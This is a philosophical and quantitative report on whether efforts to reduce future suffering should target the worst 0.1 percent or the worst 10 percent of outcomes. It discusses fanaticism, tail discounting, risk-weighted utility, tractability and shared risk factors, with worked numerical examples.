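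Rozas raises fanaticism as an objection to Baumann's book. Under expected value, preventing a sufficiently bad s-risk should be our top priority, however improbable it is. Most people find this very hard to accept, and Rozas thinks Baumann is committed to it but overlooks the problem. Rozas also concedes that nobody yet has a good alternative to expected value. People who can't accept fanaticism could still work on s-risks that are more likely but less severe, which would shift their focus from the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes towards the worst 10 percent.

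*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show why a good alternative is hard to find. You are dying, and you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives you a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 exchanges, you have less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and you die that night. The probability falls below 10 percent after about 2,300 exchanges and below 0.1 percent after about 6,900, but neither point is an obvious place to stop.

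Beckstead and Thomas call someone *reckless* if they accept every exchange of a slightly lower probability for a larger prize, and *timid* if they refuse one because no increase in the prize could make up for the slight drop in its probability. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The argument also works for suffering. A reckless person would accept many years of suffering for certain to avoid a minute chance of vastly more. A timid person would sometimes turn down a large reduction in suffering because it came with a slightly higher probability that the suffering would happen. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible here than for good outcomes. The most natural justification for it is that there is a limit to how bad things can get, but further years of misery don't seem to matter any less just because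 there have already been many.

Such a limit also leads to strange choices. Suppose that 10 billion years of misery is very close to the limit. A person might then accept 10^80 years of misery instead of 10 billion if a coin lands heads, in return for one extra second of happiness if it lands tails. And if remote galaxies already contained enough misery to bring the universe near the limit, preventing suffering on Earth would have almost no value.

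Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some very weak assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, to any finite good. Applied to suffering, this would mean caring more about the smallest chance of infinite suffering than about any finite amount. The choice between 10 percent and 0.1 percent would then hardly matter, because futures with infinite suffering would take priority over all others in either group.

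Philosophers disagree about whether to accept fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson argues that avoiding it probably leads to worse problems than accepting it, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. If Tarsney is right, two reasonable people could agree on every probability and still give the worst 0.1 percent of futures different weights.

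### Ignoring the tails

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some cut-off. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that any cut-off, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, feels somewhat arbitrary. A more serious problem is that the result depends on how finely people divide outcomes. Suppose an s-risk could happen in a hundred mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.05 percent. Someone who ignored every outcome below 0.1 percent would ignore all hundred, although their combined probability is 5 percent.

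Ignoring improbable states of the world can also lead to circular preferences, as Kosonen shows with three gambles on a random number from 1 to 100. Gamble A pays $1,000 on numbers 1 and 2, gamble B always pays $10, and gamble C pays $1,000 on number 1 and $1 on any other. If you ignore states with a probability below 2 percent, you prefer A to B, because A's 2 percent chance of $1,000 is worth $20 on average. You prefer B to C, because you ignore C's 1 percent chance of $1,000. But you also prefer C to A, because A pays more only on number 2, which you ignore, while C pays $1 more on numbers 3 to 100.

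- A beats B, because its 2 percent chance of winning just counts, which makes it worth $20.
- B beats C, because you ignore number 1, and B pays more on every other number.
- C beats A, because the two gambles pay differently on number 2. You therefore treat numbers 1 and 2 as separate states and ignore both, and C pays $1 more on all the rest.

A more careful rule, *tail discounting*, avoids these problems. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version in which you rank an option's outcomes from worst to best, set aside a fixed amount of probability at each end, and average the rest. You use the parts you set aside only to break ties. Splitting a scenario into several less probable ones makes no difference, because the rule depends on the combined probability of all outcomes that are at least as bad.

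The table shows what tail discounting does when suffering follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 2:

| Probability set aside at each end | Expected suffering ignored | Share of the rest in the worst 10% | Share of the rest in the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76% | 14% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 76% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 73% | 0% |
| 1% | 37% | 62% | 0% |

Tail discounting barely affects either threshold at a cut-off of 0.001 percent, which Beckstead and Thomas use as an illustration. At a cut-off of 0.1 percent or more, the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes no longer count, while most of the remaining suffering is still in the rest of the worst 10 percent. Tail discounting could therefore justify preferring the 10 percent threshold, but only with a cut-off far higher than 0.001 percent.

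Any cut-off also leads to odd judgements about probabilities close to it. If the cut-off is 0.1 percent, a 0.099 percent chance of torture for a trillion people is no worse than a 0.101 percent chance of torture for one person. Beckstead and Thomas don't consider this view tenable.

Kosonen's main objection is that tail discounting violates a principle called *independence*. If you prefer X to Y, then you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you X on heads to one that gives you Y on heads, as long as both give you the same thing on tails. Suppose your cut-off is 0.1 percent and you have two options:

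- The *mild* option causes 10 units of suffering for certain.
- The *risky* option has a 0.15 percent chance of causing 100,000 units and otherwise causes none.

You set aside two thirds of the risky option's chance of disaster, but the remaining 0.05 percent still contributes about 50 units, so you prefer the mild option. Now suppose you will face your chosen option only if a coin lands heads. The chance of disaster falls to 0.075 percent, all of which you ignore, so you prefer the risky option.

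Someone could exploit this with a *money pump*, a series of offers that leaves you worse off for certain. You start with the mild option on heads. Before the flip, you accept one unit of suffering to switch to the risky option. If the coin lands heads, you accept another unit to switch back. You end up with 12 units on heads and 1 on tails, instead of the 10 and 0 you would have had by refusing every offer.

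Knowing in advance how you will choose doesn't prevent the loss. Suppose you start with the risky option and can switch to the mild one for free after the flip. You know you would switch on heads, but you now prefer not to. You would therefore accept a unit of suffering to have the offer withdrawn, although you could have declined it. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid such losses, including sticking to a plan made in advance, but concludes that these money pumps are a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities.

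### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Other theories give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them. The best developed is *risk-weighted expected utility*, by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, introduces it with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who can see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has a higher expected value, but it seems rational for her to choose the 49.

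Buchak represents a person's attitude to risk with a function r, which turns one probability into another. The weight of an outcome is r(the chance of doing at least that well) minus r(the chance of doing better). With r(p) = p, this is the outcome's probability. With r(p) = p², Sheila's gamble is worth only 0.5² × 100 = 25 species to her.

You are certain to do at least as well as the worst possible outcome, and you have a chance of 1 − q of avoiding the worst q of outcomes. With r(p) = p², their combined weight is therefore

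1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q²

The worst 0.1 percent of outcomes get a weight of 0.1999 percent, almost exactly twice their probability. The worst 10 percent get 19 percent, or 1.9 times their probability. Both groups gain a lot of weight compared with typical futures, but the worst 0.1 percent gain hardly any compared with the rest of the worst 10 percent. With σ = 2, the weighting raises the worst 10 percent's share of suffering from 76 to 81 percent, and the worst 0.1 percent's share from 14 to 15 percent.

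Only extreme caution would favour focusing on the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes rather than the worst 10 percent. Under the risk function r(p) = p^100, the worst 0.1 percent get 95 times as much weight as their probability, while the worst 10 percent get 10 times as much. But under the same function, Sheila would prefer seeing 37 species for certain to a 99 percent chance of seeing 100.

Pettigrew shows that moderate caution can change major decisions. In Pettigrew's model, humanity has a one-in-100,000 chance of a long and very happy future and a one-in-10-million chance of an equally long and miserable one. Maximising expected utility favours preventing extinction. But with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, or a more cautious one, preventing extinction ranks below doing nothing, and hastening a painless extinction ranks above both. Pettigrew is agnostic about whether to accept this conclusion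 or reject one of its assumptions.

The reversal happens mainly because the theory cuts the weight of the best outcome, the happy future, by a factor of about 300, while raising the weight of the miserable future by only half. People who judge futures only by their suffering have no enormously good outcomes to discount, so this kind of weighting changes their priorities much less.

Pettigrew also argues that people should be more cautious when they choose for others. In one example, eight hikers are roped together on a dangerous mountain. Five would rather go on and three would rather turn back, but the leader can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because the attitudes of the more cautious people deserve extra weight when others could be seriously harmed. S-risks could harm vast numbers of people who have no say in today's decisions, so this argument is a reason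 to give bad futures extra weight. It is a reason to prefer the 0.1 percent threshold to the 10 percent one only if those people are as cautious as someone with r(p) = p^100.

### Counting only the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, the average harm across the worst fraction q of outcomes, can also serve as a rule of choice. The threshold is then a literal criterion instead of a rule of thumb. A person who uses this rule picks the option with the lowest average. In effect, they multiply the weight of the worst outcomes by 1/q, which is 10 at the 10 percent threshold and 1,000 at the 0.1 percent threshold, and give all other outcomes no weight.

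Suppose the worst 0.1 percent of futures each contain 100,000 units of suffering, the rest of the worst 10 percent contain 1,000, and the other 90 percent contain 10. A *narrow* policy would halve the suffering in the worst 0.1 percent. A *broad* policy would reduce the suffering in the rest of the worst 10 percent from 1,000 units to 200. The table shows the score under each rule, where lower is better:

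| Rule | No policy | Narrow policy | Broad policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering | 208 | 158 | 129 | Broad |
| Tail discounting, 0.1% cut-off | 108 | 108 | 29 | Broad |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 396 | 296 | 246 | Broad |
| Average of the worst 10% | 1,990 | 1,490 | 1,198 | Broad |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | Narrow |

The two policies reverse rank when the threshold moves from 10 to 0.1 percent, even though the futures are the same. Their ranking also depends on how much of the suffering in the worst 0.1 percent of futures the narrow policy removes. Judged by expected suffering, the narrow policy is better if it removes more than 79 percent. With r(p) = p², it needs to remove only 75 percent. The figure is again 79 percent when averaging over the worst 10 percent, because both policies affect only futures in that group. With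 tail discounting at 0.1 percent, the narrow policy has very little value even if it removes all of that suffering. The futures it improves would then be the best ones, so the rule would instead exclude 0.1 percent of all futures from among those with 1,000 units, and the score would fall only from about 108 to about 107.

Conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, can justify terrible trade-offs when that share is only 0.1 percent. It would allow suffering in the rest of the worst tenth of futures to rise from 1,000 units to 99,000 in exchange for sparing one unit in each of the worst 0.1 percent. Expected suffering would increase almost fiftyfold. Averaging the worst 10 percent instead makes such trade-offs less extreme, but it still gives no value to a policy that removes all suffering from the other 90 percent of futures. Few people who want to reduce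 suffering would accept either result, so the measure is more useful for describing a tail than for deciding what to do about it.

### Whether 0.1 percent is a tiny probability

The probabilities that make fanaticism seem absurd are far smaller than 0.1 percent. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, asks readers to imagine giving up a long and happy life for a one-in-a-googol chance of an even better one, where a googol is 10^100. The other examples in this debate also involve much smaller probabilities than one in a thousand:

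| Example | Probability |
|---|---|
| The worst 0.1 percent of outcomes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Beckstead and Thomas's illustrative cut-off for tail discounting | 1 in 100,000 |
| The long miserable future in Pettigrew's model | 1 in 10 million |
| The devil's last ticket | less than 1 in 10^21 |
| Tarsney's gamble | 1 in 10^100 |

People routinely prepare for risks of about 0.1 percent. A healthy 30-year-old in a rich country has very roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying within a year, and many people of that age buy life insurance. Astronomers look for large asteroids, although the chance that one more than 10 kilometres wide will hit Earth in a given century is less than one in a million. If Baumann is right that s-risks have a probability of at least 0.1 percent, someone can take them seriously as a group without being a fanatic.

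However, a single project may change this probability by only a tiny amount. If a project prevents one in a million of the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes, it lowers their probability by one in a billion. A project with the same proportional effect on the worst 10 percent lowers their probability by one in 10 million, which is a hundred times more but still 10,000 times less than 0.1 percent. Rozas's suggestion to work on more likely s-risks therefore only partly answers the worry about fanaticism, because someone who finds it absurd to act on a one-in-a-billion change may feel much the same about one in 10 million.

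Tarsney points out that most real decisions involve small changes to middling probabilities rather than small probabilities. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Intuitions against fanaticism apply to these cases too, but Tarsney proves that fully satisfying them requires giving up one of three very plausible principles. These are that preferences shouldn't be circular, that any outcome could be better or worse, and that people should meet a minimal requirement to prefer better outcomes to worse ones.

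Suppose you would always rather prevent one unit of suffering for certain than avoid a 0.1 percent chance of something worse, however much worse it is. There are a thousand equally likely futures, each with 1,000 units of suffering. Someone offers to remove one unit from every future and add 1,000 units to the first. You accept, because the added suffering has only a 0.1 percent chance of occurring. You then accept the same offer for each of the other futures in turn. After a thousand offers, each future has lost and gained 1,000 units, so you are back where you started, although you considered every step an improvement.

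Tail discounting avoids this circle because whether it ignores a change depends on where the change falls in the ranking, not on how small it is. Suppose that all s-risks are equally bad and that the cut-off is 0.1 percent. If s-risks have a probability of 1 percent, lowering it by one in a billion counts in full. But if their probability is 0.05 percent, the rule ignores all the suffering in them, so eliminating them counts for almost nothing, though that change is 500,000 times as large.

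## Why a large share of suffering need not mean a high priority

Someone who gives the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes their full weight still has to decide whether to work on them. It seems natural to reason that if most expected suffering lies in those futures, most of the effort should go there too. But a project is worth only the suffering it prevents, so we also need to know how much of the suffering in each future anyone can prevent. (Figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.)

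### Equal proportions and equal amounts

To value a project, we multiply the suffering it prevents in each outcome by that outcome's probability and add up the results. For a project that affects only one part of the distribution, this comes to

suffering prevented = total expected suffering × that part's share × fraction of it that the project removes

The share of suffering in the worst outcomes is only one factor in setting priorities. It determines them only if equally costly projects remove the same fraction of the suffering they target, whichever outcomes they address.

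Suppose future suffering is lognormal with σ = 2, in units that make expected suffering 100. The worst 0.1 percent of futures contribute 14 of the 100 expected units and average about 13,800 units each. The rest of the worst 10 percent contribute 63 and average about 630 each. The median future contains 13.5 units.

A hypothetical *extreme* project targets the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes, and a *moderate* project targets the rest of the worst 10 percent. They cost the same, and both turn some of their target futures into median ones. If each cuts the probability of its target by 1 percent, the extreme project prevents 0.14 units of expected suffering and the moderate project prevents 0.61, because the moderate project's target holds more of the suffering.

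The ranking reverses if each project shifts the same amount of probability, say 0.001 percentage points. That still cuts the probability of the worst 0.1 percent by 1 percent, which prevents 0.14 units. It cuts the probability of the rest of the worst 10 percent by only about one part in 10,000, which prevents 0.006 units. The project aimed at the worst 0.1 percent now prevents 22 times as much, because each future it averts is so much worse.

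Sometimes a project that targets both the larger share of suffering and the more severe futures still prevents less suffering. Suppose the worst 0.1 percent of futures hold 60 of the 100 units of suffering and the rest of the worst 10 percent hold 30. The extreme project then ranks higher on both share and severity. But if those futures are so bad because they are hard to prevent, the extreme project might remove only 0.1 percent of the suffering it targets, while the moderate one removes 1 percent. The moderate project would then prevent 0.3 units and the extreme one 0.06.

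*High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on existential risk, shows that the value of reducing a risk depends on whether the reduction is a proportion of the risk or a fixed amount. In its simplest model, each century that humanity survives has a value v, and the probability of extinction in any century is r. If humanity survives the present century, its expected value is v/r. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it by f × r, so the project is worth f × r × v/r, or fv. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 percent is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent. A project that lowers the risk by a fixed amount f is worth fv/r, which is a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2 percent as when it is 20 percent.

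Which assumption is more realistic depends on the project. A safeguard that stops one attempted atrocity in a hundred has a proportional effect, however common the attempts are. Closing off one path to disaster removes a fixed amount of probability, but it can't remove more than 0.1 percentage points from the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes.

### When worse futures are harder to prevent

*Tractability* is how much a given amount of effort achieves. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann considers it as good a reason to focus on some futures as the amount of suffering in them. He also suggests that futures with more suffering may be less tractable, since some may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there. For example, a ruler who has crushed all opposition can cause more suffering and leaves fewer people able to stop it. But people today would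 be acting before such a ruler took power, so tractability for them depends on how hard that future is to avoid rather than how hard it would be to improve once the ruler was in power.

Even a modest difference in tractability can change which futures come first. Suppose σ is 3.5, so that the worst 0.1 percent of futures hold 66 percent of expected suffering. Suppose also that the fraction of suffering a given effort can remove is proportional to S^(−b), where S is the amount of suffering in a future. The amount removed is then proportional to S^(1 − b), which is lognormal with a spread of (1 − b)σ. The worst q of futures therefore hold this share of the *preventable* suffering:

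Φ((1 − b)σ − z)

| Fraction removable when a future is ten times as bad | Preventable suffering in the worst 10% | Preventable suffering in the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 99% | 66% |
| A quarter smaller | 96% | 49% |
| Half as large | 88% | 26% |
| A tenth as large | 10% | 0.1% |

If the removable fraction shrinks by just a quarter with each tenfold increase in suffering, the worst 0.1 percent of futures no longer contain most of the preventable suffering, though the worst 10 percent still contain almost all of it. In the last row, the same effort prevents the same number of units in every future, so a group of futures matters only in proportion to its probability.

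Tractability could also increase with severity. If a future requires several things to go wrong, people can avert it by preventing any one of them. If the removable fraction doubled with each tenfold increase in suffering, the worst 0.1 percent's share of preventable suffering would rise from 14 to 31 percent at σ = 2. Nobody has estimated how the removable fraction of future suffering changes with severity, or even established whether it rises or falls.

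Ranking problems and working down the list can also go wrong when the benefits of different projects are uncertain and correlated. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) examines this method in areas such as counterterrorism and environmental protection. Under those conditions, funding the top of the list reduces risk less than choosing a good combination of projects. Suppose, for example, that two projects would each prevent the same 10 units of suffering by blocking the same disaster, and a third would prevent 6 units elsewhere. A ranking favours the two larger projects, which together prevent 10 units. Replacing one of them with the third raises the total to 16.

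### Vinding's reply to the fat-tail argument

Magnus Vinding wrote the Center for Reducing Suffering's essay on fat-tailed distributions in response to the common view that, because many kinds of catastrophe follow power laws, people should concentrate on preventing a few unlikely but disastrous scenarios. Vinding accepts, for the sake of argument, that future suffering has a fat tail, and asks what follows.

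The concentration of suffering in the worst futures does mean that people can mostly neglect the mildest ones, which contain little expected suffering to prevent. Similarly, a government that wanted to raise money efficiently would gain little by taxing the poorest 60 percent of Americans, who own very little of the country's wealth. But we can't tell from this concentration alone how many of the worst futures to include.

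Even the worst 1 percent of futures may have too many different causes for a narrow programme to address. The richest 1 percent of Americans, for comparison, are more than three million people who made their money in many different industries. Vinding therefore distinguishes between *relative* narrowness, which means covering a small share of all the possibilities, and *absolute* narrowness, which means covering a small number of them. For example, the 135 words that make up half of a large collection of English texts are a small share of its vocabulary, but they are still many words. A fat tail may justify working on the worst 3 percent of scenarios, but it takes much more evidence to justify working on three particular scenarios.

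Vinding then questions whether people should concentrate even on the worst 3 percent. Vinding claims only that a broad strategy may prevent more suffering overall than a narrow one, even if it does less in the very worst cases, and gives two reasons. First, some actions, such as persuading more people to care about preventing suffering, help with many sources at once. Second, each source may offer a few opportunities that take few resources, and a narrow strategy would miss most of them. Building a movement of people who want to reduce suffering could both address many sources at once and make use of these opportunities.

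The tail share, T(q), determines how much more effective a narrow strategy must be than a broad one. If a broad strategy removes the same fraction of suffering from every future, a strategy that affects only the worst q must remove at least 1/T(q) times that fraction from its targets to prevent as much suffering. With σ = 2, this is 1.3 times for the worst 10 percent, 1.8 times for the worst 3 percent and 7.3 times for the worst 0.1 percent. With σ = 3.5, it is only 1.5 times for the worst 0.1 percent. Specialists could plausibly be 1.5 times as effective on their own subject as generalists, but being seven times as effective is much harder.

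Uncertainty about which scenarios are worst makes it riskier to focus narrowly. Vinding compares it to trying to draw the longest of a hundred tickets. If we choose by speculation, we will probably draw a shorter one. Suppose one of a hundred scenarios accounts for half of future suffering and the other 99 share the rest equally. People who knew which was worst would need to be only twice as effective as a broad strategy to justify working on that scenario alone. If they had only a one-in-five chance of picking it, their choice would account for about 10 percent of future suffering on average, and they would need to be almost ten times as effective. Broad research and a larger movement could also help people identify the worst scenario, and this help is most valuable when they know the least.

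A careful estimate of expected suffering already allows for this doubt, because a scenario that might not be the worst gets a lower estimate. But people may allow for too little. Vinding points to *belief digitization*, the tendency to treat the most plausible hypothesis as if it were certainly true, and to overconfidence in general. These biases are a reason to distrust a very narrow plan, but we can't infer from them how much broader it should be.

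### Dangers nobody has thought of

In a footnote to *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann credits Vinding with the point that people who argue for focusing on the worst cases usually describe specific ways the future could go very badly, and so overlook the ways nobody has thought of. Someone can therefore believe that extreme outcomes dominate expected suffering and still prefer robust strategies, which do some good across many scenarios, to a bet on any particular one.

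Baumann's typology separates known from unknown s-risks, and targeted work can address only the known ones. Suppose σ is 3.5 and half of the suffering in the worst 0.1 percent of futures comes from unknown dangers. Known dangers in those futures then account for 33 percent of all expected suffering instead of 66 percent, so targeted work on them must be about 3 times as effective as broad work instead of 1.5 times. This assumes that broad work reduces unknown dangers as much as known ones, which is plausible if they share causes such as indifference to suffering, but nobody can check that assumption.

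DiGiovanni (2025) goes much further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, arguing that if many of the futures that matter have never occurred to us, we can't say whether any strategy has better expected consequences than another. This would undermine the case for robust strategies as well as targeted ones, because calling a strategy robust is a claim about its effects in futures we haven't imagined.

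Vinding (2022), in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, gives a reason to be less pessimistic. A chess player can't foresee how a game will end but still knows that some strategies are better than others, and the same is true in business, politics and engineering. These analogies are limited because chess players have learned from millions of finished games, while nobody has seen how an attempt to prevent an s-risk turned out. Vinding acknowledges that uncertainty is greater for people who want to help all sentient beings, but still thinks they can identify some reasonably robust strategies.

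### The case for targeted work

DiGiovanni's guide describes targeted and broad work as the two ends of a spectrum. Targeted work starts from a clear model of how a particular s-risk could happen and tries to block that path. It changes only a few factors, which people can study closely, so there are fewer side effects to predict.

Broad work can have harmful side effects that are hard to foresee. If future civilisations care about more kinds of beings, they might choose to create those beings in enormous numbers, and some would have miserable lives. Campaigning for the view that suffering matters most could provoke others to campaign against it, wasting both sides' efforts. Such campaigning could also encourage some people to take drastic action based on a crude model of the world.

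Another advantage of working on a neglected problem is that other people are less likely to have already taken the best opportunities. DiGiovanni contrasts such problems with political polarisation. Reducing polarisation might reduce s-risks, but many people already work on it because they want better government. A narrow technical problem that matters mainly for s-risks may have nobody else working on it.

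A group of futures with a smaller share of expected suffering can be a better place to spend money if it currently receives little. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a group removes the same fraction of the suffering in it. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the group's share of suffering divided by current spending on it. With σ = 2, the worst 0.1 percent of futures hold 14 percent of expected suffering, and the rest of the worst 10 percent hold 63 percent. If the worst 0.1 percent received only 1 percent of the money spent on these two groups, an extra dollar there would prevent about 22 times as much suffering as a dollar spent on the rest. If both groups received equal amounts, it would prevent less than a quarter as much.

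Targeted work can still go wrong, however. DiGiovanni counts efforts to align AI with human intentions as relatively targeted, but thinks they could backfire, for example by giving cruel people control of a powerful technology. A plan that relies on a single model of how it will work can also fail because of one overlooked fact, and people tend to overestimate how well such plans will do. Neglect strengthens the case for working on a problem only if the problem is hard enough that others wouldn't solve it anyway. DiGiovanni thinks it's unclear whether deep uncertainty favours targeted or broad work.

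### Whether futures fall into two groups

A similar debate has taken place over existential risks, which threaten human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *Maxipok*, a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding any existential catastrophe. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that focusing only on this probability depends on an assumption they call *Dichotomy*. It requires that, whatever anyone does, nearly all likely futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value. It also requires that people can change the probability of landing in the low-value cluster, and that differences within each cluster are small compared with the gap between them.

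They divide the value of an action into two parts. If P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the average value of the future when humanity does avoid it, then an action that changes P to P′ and K to K′ is worth

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

Only the first part matters under maxipok. In one of their examples, a strong world government would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction but make every surviving future 5 percent less valuable. If K is 100, the first part is 0.01 × 100, or 1, and the second is −5. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, although that would lower the expected value of the future by 4 units.

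The same test works for suffering. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, B the average suffering if it occurs and M the average suffering otherwise. A project that changes these to p′, B′ and M′ prevents

(p − p′)(B − M) + p′(B − B′) + (1 − p′)(M − M′)

The three terms represent fewer catastrophes, milder catastrophes and milder ordinary futures. Someone who cares only about making catastrophes less likely ignores the last two.

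Prioritizing the worst outcomes because they contain a large share of expected suffering can lead to harmful choices. Suppose catastrophes have a probability of 0.1 percent and contain 100,000 units of suffering, while other futures average 108. A policy that halved the probability of catastrophe would prevent 50 units of expected suffering. But if it also doubled the suffering in all other futures, it would add 108 units, for a net increase of 58.

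MacAskill and Assadi give two general arguments against Dichotomy, and both bear on suffering. The first is that different groups may control different parts of space, so the overall value of the future could lie anywhere between the extremes. By the same reasoning, if a cruel group controlled a tenth of the settled universe, the future might contain a tenth as much suffering as if the group controlled all of it. The second is that someone who is unsure whether futures are dichotomous should usually expect a distribution that isn't. The exception is when far more is at stake if Dichotomy is true, which could matter for suffering because even a small chance of a very wide spread can dominate the expected total.

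Differences within the bad cluster are probably not small either. MacAskill and Assadi argue that a hellish future with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad, and that badness has no lower bound. If suffering follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, a future at the threshold of the worst 0.1 percent contains 37 times as much suffering as one at the threshold of the worst 10 percent. Making a catastrophe milder can therefore be as valuable as making it less likely.

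Future suffering probably fails the Dichotomy test, but a smooth distribution with a heavy enough tail could also justify focusing on the worst outcomes. With σ = 5, there is no gap between mild and terrible futures, yet the worst 0.1 percent account for 97 percent of expected suffering. If people could remove the same fraction of suffering wherever they worked, they could then ignore almost all other outcomes. With σ = 2, ignoring those outcomes would miss 86 percent of expected suffering.

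Readers who discussed *Against Maxipok*, an online summary of the argument, raised objections that apply here too. One said that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, so we should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules. That reader also thought a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which *most* lasting changes for the worse remove over 90 percent of the future's value, might be enough to guide many decisions. Another pointed out that rival governments may find it easier to agree on avoiding disaster than on what kind of future to build. A focus on the worst outcomes might have the same practical advantage, even if it sometimes leads to the wrong project.

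MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on *grand challenges*, events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is unrelated to the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes. If each project cut the probability of its target by 1 percent, the extreme project would reduce expected suffering by 0.14 percent and the moderate project by 0.61 percent, so both would pass a similar test for suffering.

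### Shared risk factors and a safe distance

People may not have to choose between the far tail and a broad approach if the same conditions lead to many kinds of bad future. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival (2025) recommends working on risk factors that s-risks share with other problems, such as indifference to some kinds of beings, escalating conflict and cruelty among the powerful. Ajantaival argues that people can keep civilisation at a safe distance from the worst outcomes without knowing exactly what they are, just as doctors can recommend exercise and a good diet without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. This "bounding approach" comes from Vinding's work on politics.

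The approach relies on risk factors making each other worse. Baumann guesses that a world with all four of his main risk factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one. If so, work on a common risk factor also makes the most extreme outcomes less likely. In the earlier example, three independent factors each have a 10 percent chance of going badly. If someone lowers each chance to 9 percent, the probability that at least one goes badly falls by 9 percent, from 27.1 to 24.6 percent, while the probability that all three do falls by 27 percent, from 0.1 to 0.073 percent. Broad work can therefore reduce the most extreme futures by a larger proportion than the milder ones.

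Ajantaival also concludes that it is better to keep many risk factors at fairly safe levels than to eliminate any one of them. This doesn't follow from their interaction alone. Lowering one factor from 10 to 7 percent reduces the probability that all three go badly by 30 percent, slightly more than lowering each of the three from 10 to 9 percent does. Spreading the effort is better if each further improvement in the same factor becomes harder. For example, if the same effort could lower a single factor only to 8 percent, it would reduce the probability that all three go badly by only 20 percent.

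Shared risk factors also have practical advantages. People with very different values can agree that less conflict and cruelty would be good, so those who want to prevent s-risks can find allies who have never heard of s-risks. Ajantaival suggests turning these factors into positive goals, such as more cooperation, because such goals are more motivating and progress towards them is easier to measure. But these goals are only proxies for reducing suffering, and Ajantaival warns against pursuing them so single-mindedly that people lose sight of that aim. Popular goals also tend to attract more workers and money, so an extra person may achieve less by working on them than on a neglected problem that few others would recognise as important.

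## Which risks come first under each threshold

Two people who agree on the probability and severity of every possible future can still have different priorities if one looks at the worst 10 percent of outcomes and the other at the worst 0.1 percent. An invented example with four futures shows how this happens, and the same reasoning helps with the s-risks that researchers actually worry about. (Figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.)

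### Four invented futures

| Future | Probability | Suffering | Contribution to expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly painless | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary suffering continues | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Indifferent exploitation on a vast scale | 9.9% | 100 | 9.9 |
| Deliberate infliction | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

Expected suffering is 20.3 units. The worst 10 percent of outcomes include exploitation and deliberate infliction, which together account for 98 percent of expected suffering. The worst 0.1 percent include only deliberate infliction, which accounts for 49 percent. Someone using the 10 percent threshold therefore has two problems of almost equal size to work on, while someone using the 0.1 percent threshold considers only deliberate infliction. Neither would address ordinary suffering, which contributes the remaining 2 percent.

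The severity of deliberate infliction is the hardest number to defend, because nobody has seen a future like that. If it were 1,000 units instead of 10,000, the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes would account for 9 percent of expected suffering. If it were 100,000, they would account for 91 percent. The worst 10 percent account for at least 96 percent in all three cases, so a tenfold error hardly affects the case for focusing on them, but it can change which problem among them to work on first.

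Suppose three projects cost the same. One removes 1 percent of the suffering in the exploitation futures, another removes 1 percent of the suffering in the deliberate infliction futures, and a shared project removes 0.5 percent in both. The table shows how many units of expected suffering each would prevent:

| Severity of deliberate infliction | Project against exploitation | Project against deliberate infliction | Shared project |
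|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 0.099 | 0.1 | 0.0995 |
| 100,000 | 0.099 | 1 | 0.55 |

At 10,000 units, the three projects are so close that small differences in effectiveness decide the order. The project against deliberate infliction would prevent 0.2 units and easily come first if it removed 2 percent of its target, but it would prevent only 0.05 and come last if it removed 0.5 percent. To match the project against exploitation, it would have to remove 9.9 percent at 1,000 units but only 0.1 percent at 100,000.

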